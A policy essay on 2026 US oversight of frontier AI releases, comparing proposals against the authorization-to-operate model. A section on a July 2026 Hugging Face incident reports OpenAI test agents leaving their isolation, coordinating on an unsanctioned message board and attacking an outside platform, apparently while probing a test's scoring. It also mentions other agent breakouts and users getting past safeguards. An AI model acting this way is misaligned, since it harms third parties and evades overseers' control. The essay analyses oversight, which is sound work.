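Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves when to release a frontier model and who could use it. The US government then began to intervene, although it had published no standard for judging a model. Developers, legislators and advocacy groups meanwhile proposed more formal arrangements, some of which resemble an authorization to operate (ATO).

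### How the government began to control releases

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners with the government. The director of the NSA would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

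A draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to tell Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models it had just unveiled, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share one underlying model, but Anthropic designed Fable 5 for the public and removed some of the safeguards from Mythos 5 for selected users. The department cited reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and it gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's account in Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, as Reuters reported in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

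On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

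In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating which organizations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

An official said in August that the voluntary framework was final, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

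### Approval without a signature

OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's abilities before launching GPT-5.6, and gave it details of the first customers. The government therefore had evidence, and the limit on customers worked like a condition in an ATO. But no public document identifies an official who found the remaining risk acceptable, and the White House denies approving anything. If a customer had used the model to attack a hospital, OpenAI could have said it followed the government's wishes, and the government could have said the release was OpenAI's decision.

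ARI, an advocacy group that wants a federal regulator for frontier AI, complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". The Commerce Department did give a reason for acting against Anthropic. But almost any model's safeguards fail sometimes, and without a published standard a developer can't know what failure rate is acceptable.

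Publishing the tests would let developers train a model to pass them and would show attackers which abilities to look for, so there are good reasons to keep them secret. But the government could still publish which kinds of risk it considers, who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can appeal. Secrecy favors large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the government's preview of the framework largely left out open-source developers.

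Unpublished criteria also make it hard to rule out improper motives. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the government over military use of its models when the June order arrived. Nothing in these reports shows that the dispute influenced the order, but outsiders have no published standard to check the order against. The NSA's threshold is also narrow. It measures only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon might fall outside the framework.

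### Five designs for a sign-off

The simplest design leaves the decision with the company and makes one person answerable for it. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that each large developer name the officer primarily accountable for carrying out its safety framework and certify its compliance every year. An outline by Representative Pramila Jayapal would have executives sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so the threat would encourage honest reporting, but an executive could truthfully certify an alarming test result and release the model anyway without committing perjury. Her outline therefore also requires federal approval before the release of high-risk systems.

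OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposes adding an outside evaluator without a veto. The evaluator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. Khan (2026), in a critical reading for the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that this is not really a gate. She accepts the case against having a government censor between a company and its customers, but says that neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

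Anthropic thinks there should ultimately be a way to block dangerous models, and offers several options for building one. An agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

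The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. Under the second restriction, the agency would resemble an inspector general with the power to punish more than an authorizing official, because it would check only that somebody competent had judged the risk.

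Some legislators want the government to review AI models before release. The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). ARI would let senior officials halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

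Several of these plans include private auditors. OpenAI's plan would have a developer hire an auditor every year to check compliance with safety requirements, including the developer's own framework. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Khan compares such auditors to FedRAMP's third-party assessors. She argues that private assessors make sense when there are too many products for the government to test, but that there are only about five frontier developers.

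Where private evaluators are necessary, Anthropic suggests paying them from a common fund, rating them, and choosing at random among the best ones for high-stakes cases. GCC High's assessors reportedly reported their doubts privately. Evaluators would have less reason to do that if their next job did not depend on pleasing the developer.

Any of these designs could include a machine-readable deployment certificate, a digitally signed file listing the exact model version, the uses the signatory approved, the tests behind the decision and the approval's expiry date. A data center's software would check the file before running the model, and the issuer could revoke it through a public list. This would prevent authorizations from lapsing unnoticed, as several did at the Office of Personnel Management. But a valid certificate would not show that the signatory's judgment was sound.

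| Design | Who accepts the risk | On what evidence | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named executive | The executive, for the company | The developer's own tests | The company |
| Evaluator without a veto (OpenAI) | The developer | CAISI's evaluation and the developer's tests | The developer |
| Agency that can block (Anthropic) | The developer | Risk reports and an outside evaluation | The agency, or a court at its request |
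| Private auditor | The developer | An audit of compliance | The developer, unless a regulator can act on the audit |
| Machine-readable certificate | Whoever signs it | The tests listed in the certificate | The issuer, on computers that check |

In the first four designs, the developer accepts the risk and the government at most objects. No public official accepts the risk on behalf of the people exposed to it.

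The bills' prospects are unclear. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

### Does a frontier model meet the conditions for an ATO?

An ATO rests on five assumptions about a system and the people who judge it. These assumptions hold better for a *hosted* model, which runs on computers the developer controls, than for *released weights*. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model independently of the developer.

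| Condition | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded system | Yes for the computers, no for the uses | No |
| An agreed list of controls | Only for ordinary security | Few controls survive release |
| A competent, independent assessor | Possible, but in short supply | Possible before release |
| An official who can accept the risk for those exposed | Not at present | Not at present |
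| An off switch | Yes, with exceptions | No |

Authorization to operate requires a system with a defined boundary. An assessor can list the servers, accounts and filters behind a hosted model and record which version is running, but can't list what customers will do with it. An agent built on the model may also act on computers that belong to neither the developer nor the customer. If the developer releases the weights, the technical boundary disappears too, because users can remove the filters, retrain the model and connect it to any tools they like. The product in use may then differ greatly from the one the assessor tested.

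An authorization regime would need an agreed list of controls. NIST's catalog covers the security of a hosted model reasonably well, including protection against theft of the weights, but no comparable catalog exists for the model's behavior. Khan says that state laws, the European code and the companies' voluntary commitments use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. She also finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Agreement could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government had not settled which incidents companies must report.

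**The regime needs a competent and independent assessor.** Anthropic and ARI both say that a mature market of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The government has secret information about weapons and cyberattacks, but it would have to recruit people who know how frontier models work, many of them from the developers. Khan therefore wants cooling-off periods and rules that keep staff away from decisions about former employers. This condition looks achievable if Congress funds it, because there are so few developers to examine. Khan estimates that a House draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI.

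**An official with authority to accept the risk for those exposed.** An agency's authorizing official acts under laws passed by elected representatives. No official has similar authority over a private company's model, although Congress could grant it. Even then, an American official could not accept the risk on behalf of people in other countries, who would be just as vulnerable to an engineered disease. The June export order treated foreigners only as a possible source of danger, and none of the American proposals gives them a say.

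An authorization can be revoked effectively only if the system can be switched off. Anthropic's shutdown in June showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from every user. Revoking authorization would be harder if hospitals and banks depended on the model, because they would be harmed too, as refusing GCC High would have harmed the agencies using it. Released weights can't be recalled, and Khan notes that the developer can't observe incidents involving them. The same is true of stolen weights.

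Switching off a hosted model also won't stop harm that can continue without it, such as the spread of a contagious virus the model helped somebody create. An ATO is a reasonable way to manage losses that stop growing when the system stops, but for losses that keep growing, the official would have to judge the risk correctly before authorizing the model.

An official who authorizes the release of a model's weights cannot reverse the decision, so a review date or a list of trigger events would serve no purpose. The official could instead require the developer to host the model for several months before releasing the weights, and watch how people misuse it. This would delay researchers who use open weights to study models without a developer's permission. The hosting period would also reveal only the dangers that appear while the developer's safeguards are working.

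### The Hugging Face incident

Most of these proposals focus on release, but a model can do harm before then. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. The agents had been taking part in an internal test of advanced hacking that used an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

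METR investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

A review just before public release would have come too late. The June executive order allows a developer to ask whether a model still in development is powerful enough for the framework to cover, but it does not govern how the developer tests the model.

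The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. It might not have applied to this one, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Whether Anthropic's proposed reporting duty would have applied is also arguable, because it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. ARI's blueprint comes closer to covering the incident, since it treats a developer's internal use of a model as deployment.

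Authorization should therefore begin before dangerous tests, but an official can't require a test's results as a condition of allowing the test. The official could authorize the test environment instead of the model. An assessor would try to reach the internet from inside the environment, check whether supposedly isolated agents could communicate, and confirm that staff could stop every agent at once.

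The ATO process suits a test environment much better than it suits a model's behavior, because a test environment raises ordinary security questions about a bounded system with a known owner. Federal practice offers a precedent, since an authorizing official can already approve a short live test before all of a system's controls are in place.

Developers could object that more paperwork would delay the tests they use to find out whether a model is dangerous. One authorization could cover many tests in the same environment, which would limit the delay. It should lapse before the developer tests a substantially more capable model, since that model might find a way out of the environment that the assessor and earlier models had missed.

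Officials would also need to hear about failures quickly. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other developers have since disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only because independent researchers had discovered them. In October the president's AI task force warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report security incidents. In November, however, it urged agencies to limit companies' liability for such incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

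### Could reviewers keep up?

An authorization regime for frontier AI would not work if reviews took 210 days, the average that one official gave for federal authorizations. A review of GPT-5.6 Sol that began on 26 June, when OpenAI announced the model's limited release, would have ended on 22 January 2027. OpenAI began releasing the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, 69 days after that announcement. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September.

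A 30-day review would fit between these releases. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year. At 30 days each, the agency would have between two and three reviews under way on average, compared with about 17 if each took 210 days. OpenAI proposes thresholds to determine which later versions need a new evaluation, so that a minor update doesn't restart the process.

The agency would still need to decide what happens if an evaluation isn't finished by the deadline. Under an ATO, a new system cannot operate until the official signs. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. The American AI Security Act would also permit deployment if the government failed to finish on time. Khan points out that such a rule constrains developers less as the evaluator becomes more overloaded.

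If the model could be kept off indefinitely, a reviewer could block its release without ever justifying a refusal. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. If the evidence was still missing when the extension ended, the agency could issue a written refusal, which the developer could challenge in court.

Thirty days may be enough to find out whether a model can complete known hacking tasks, but not to rule out rare and disastrous failures.

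### A workable sign-off or proof of safety?

Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, which is a good argument for a sign-off. A regulator that demanded proof would have to refuse every model or quietly accept something less. Congress faced a similar choice with government computers and asked for protection in proportion to the risk.

A sign-off would at least make somebody state what the tests found, what remains unknown and who will answer for the decision. The official who signs could also limit the damage from a mistake by restricting who uses the model first, withholding dangerous functions and setting an end date for the authorization. The realistic alternative may be a repeat of what happened in June, when the government gave a company 90 minutes to act under unpublished criteria.

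One objection is that protecting systems in proportion to their risk depends on learning from failures, and some failures of a frontier model might be too severe to learn from. Officials would also be under pressure to authorize models, as they were to authorize HealthCare.gov before its launch. The pressure would come from companies with billions of dollars at stake and from an administration that fears losing the country's lead over China.

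Fixed grounds for refusal would help the official resist pressure to sign. Anthropic's list includes a useful one, which treats an evaluator's lack of time or access as a violation in itself. An official bound by that rule could not authorize a model that nobody had properly examined.

Opponents worry that a signature would make an unassessed risk look acceptable. Customers, investors and foreign governments would probably take it to mean that the model was safe, even if the reviewers had studied only its hacking abilities. After a disaster, the developer could cite the approval in its defense, and the official who gave it would also have a reason to defend it. Khan adds that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. Unless a public body kept the final say over those methods, she warns, the government would lend its credibility to "what is effectively industry preference".

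The government already influences releases, so developers can cite its involvement even if it refuses to create a formal process. A written decision could be more honest, because it could state whether the official had accepted each type of risk, refused it or been unable to assess it. The law could also prevent developers from using the decision to avoid liability. Anthropic proposes that compliance with federal rules should not by itself protect a company from lawsuits, and OpenAI also opposes blanket protection.

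A finding of "unable to assess" would need its own consequences. A developer might host the model for a small group of users until a fixed date while gathering the missing evidence, but it could not release the weights. If the unknown risk was a catastrophe that switching off the model couldn't stop, even this limited release should wait.

The warning would also have to appear wherever people checked whether the model had approval, which FedRAMP's warning about GCC High did not.
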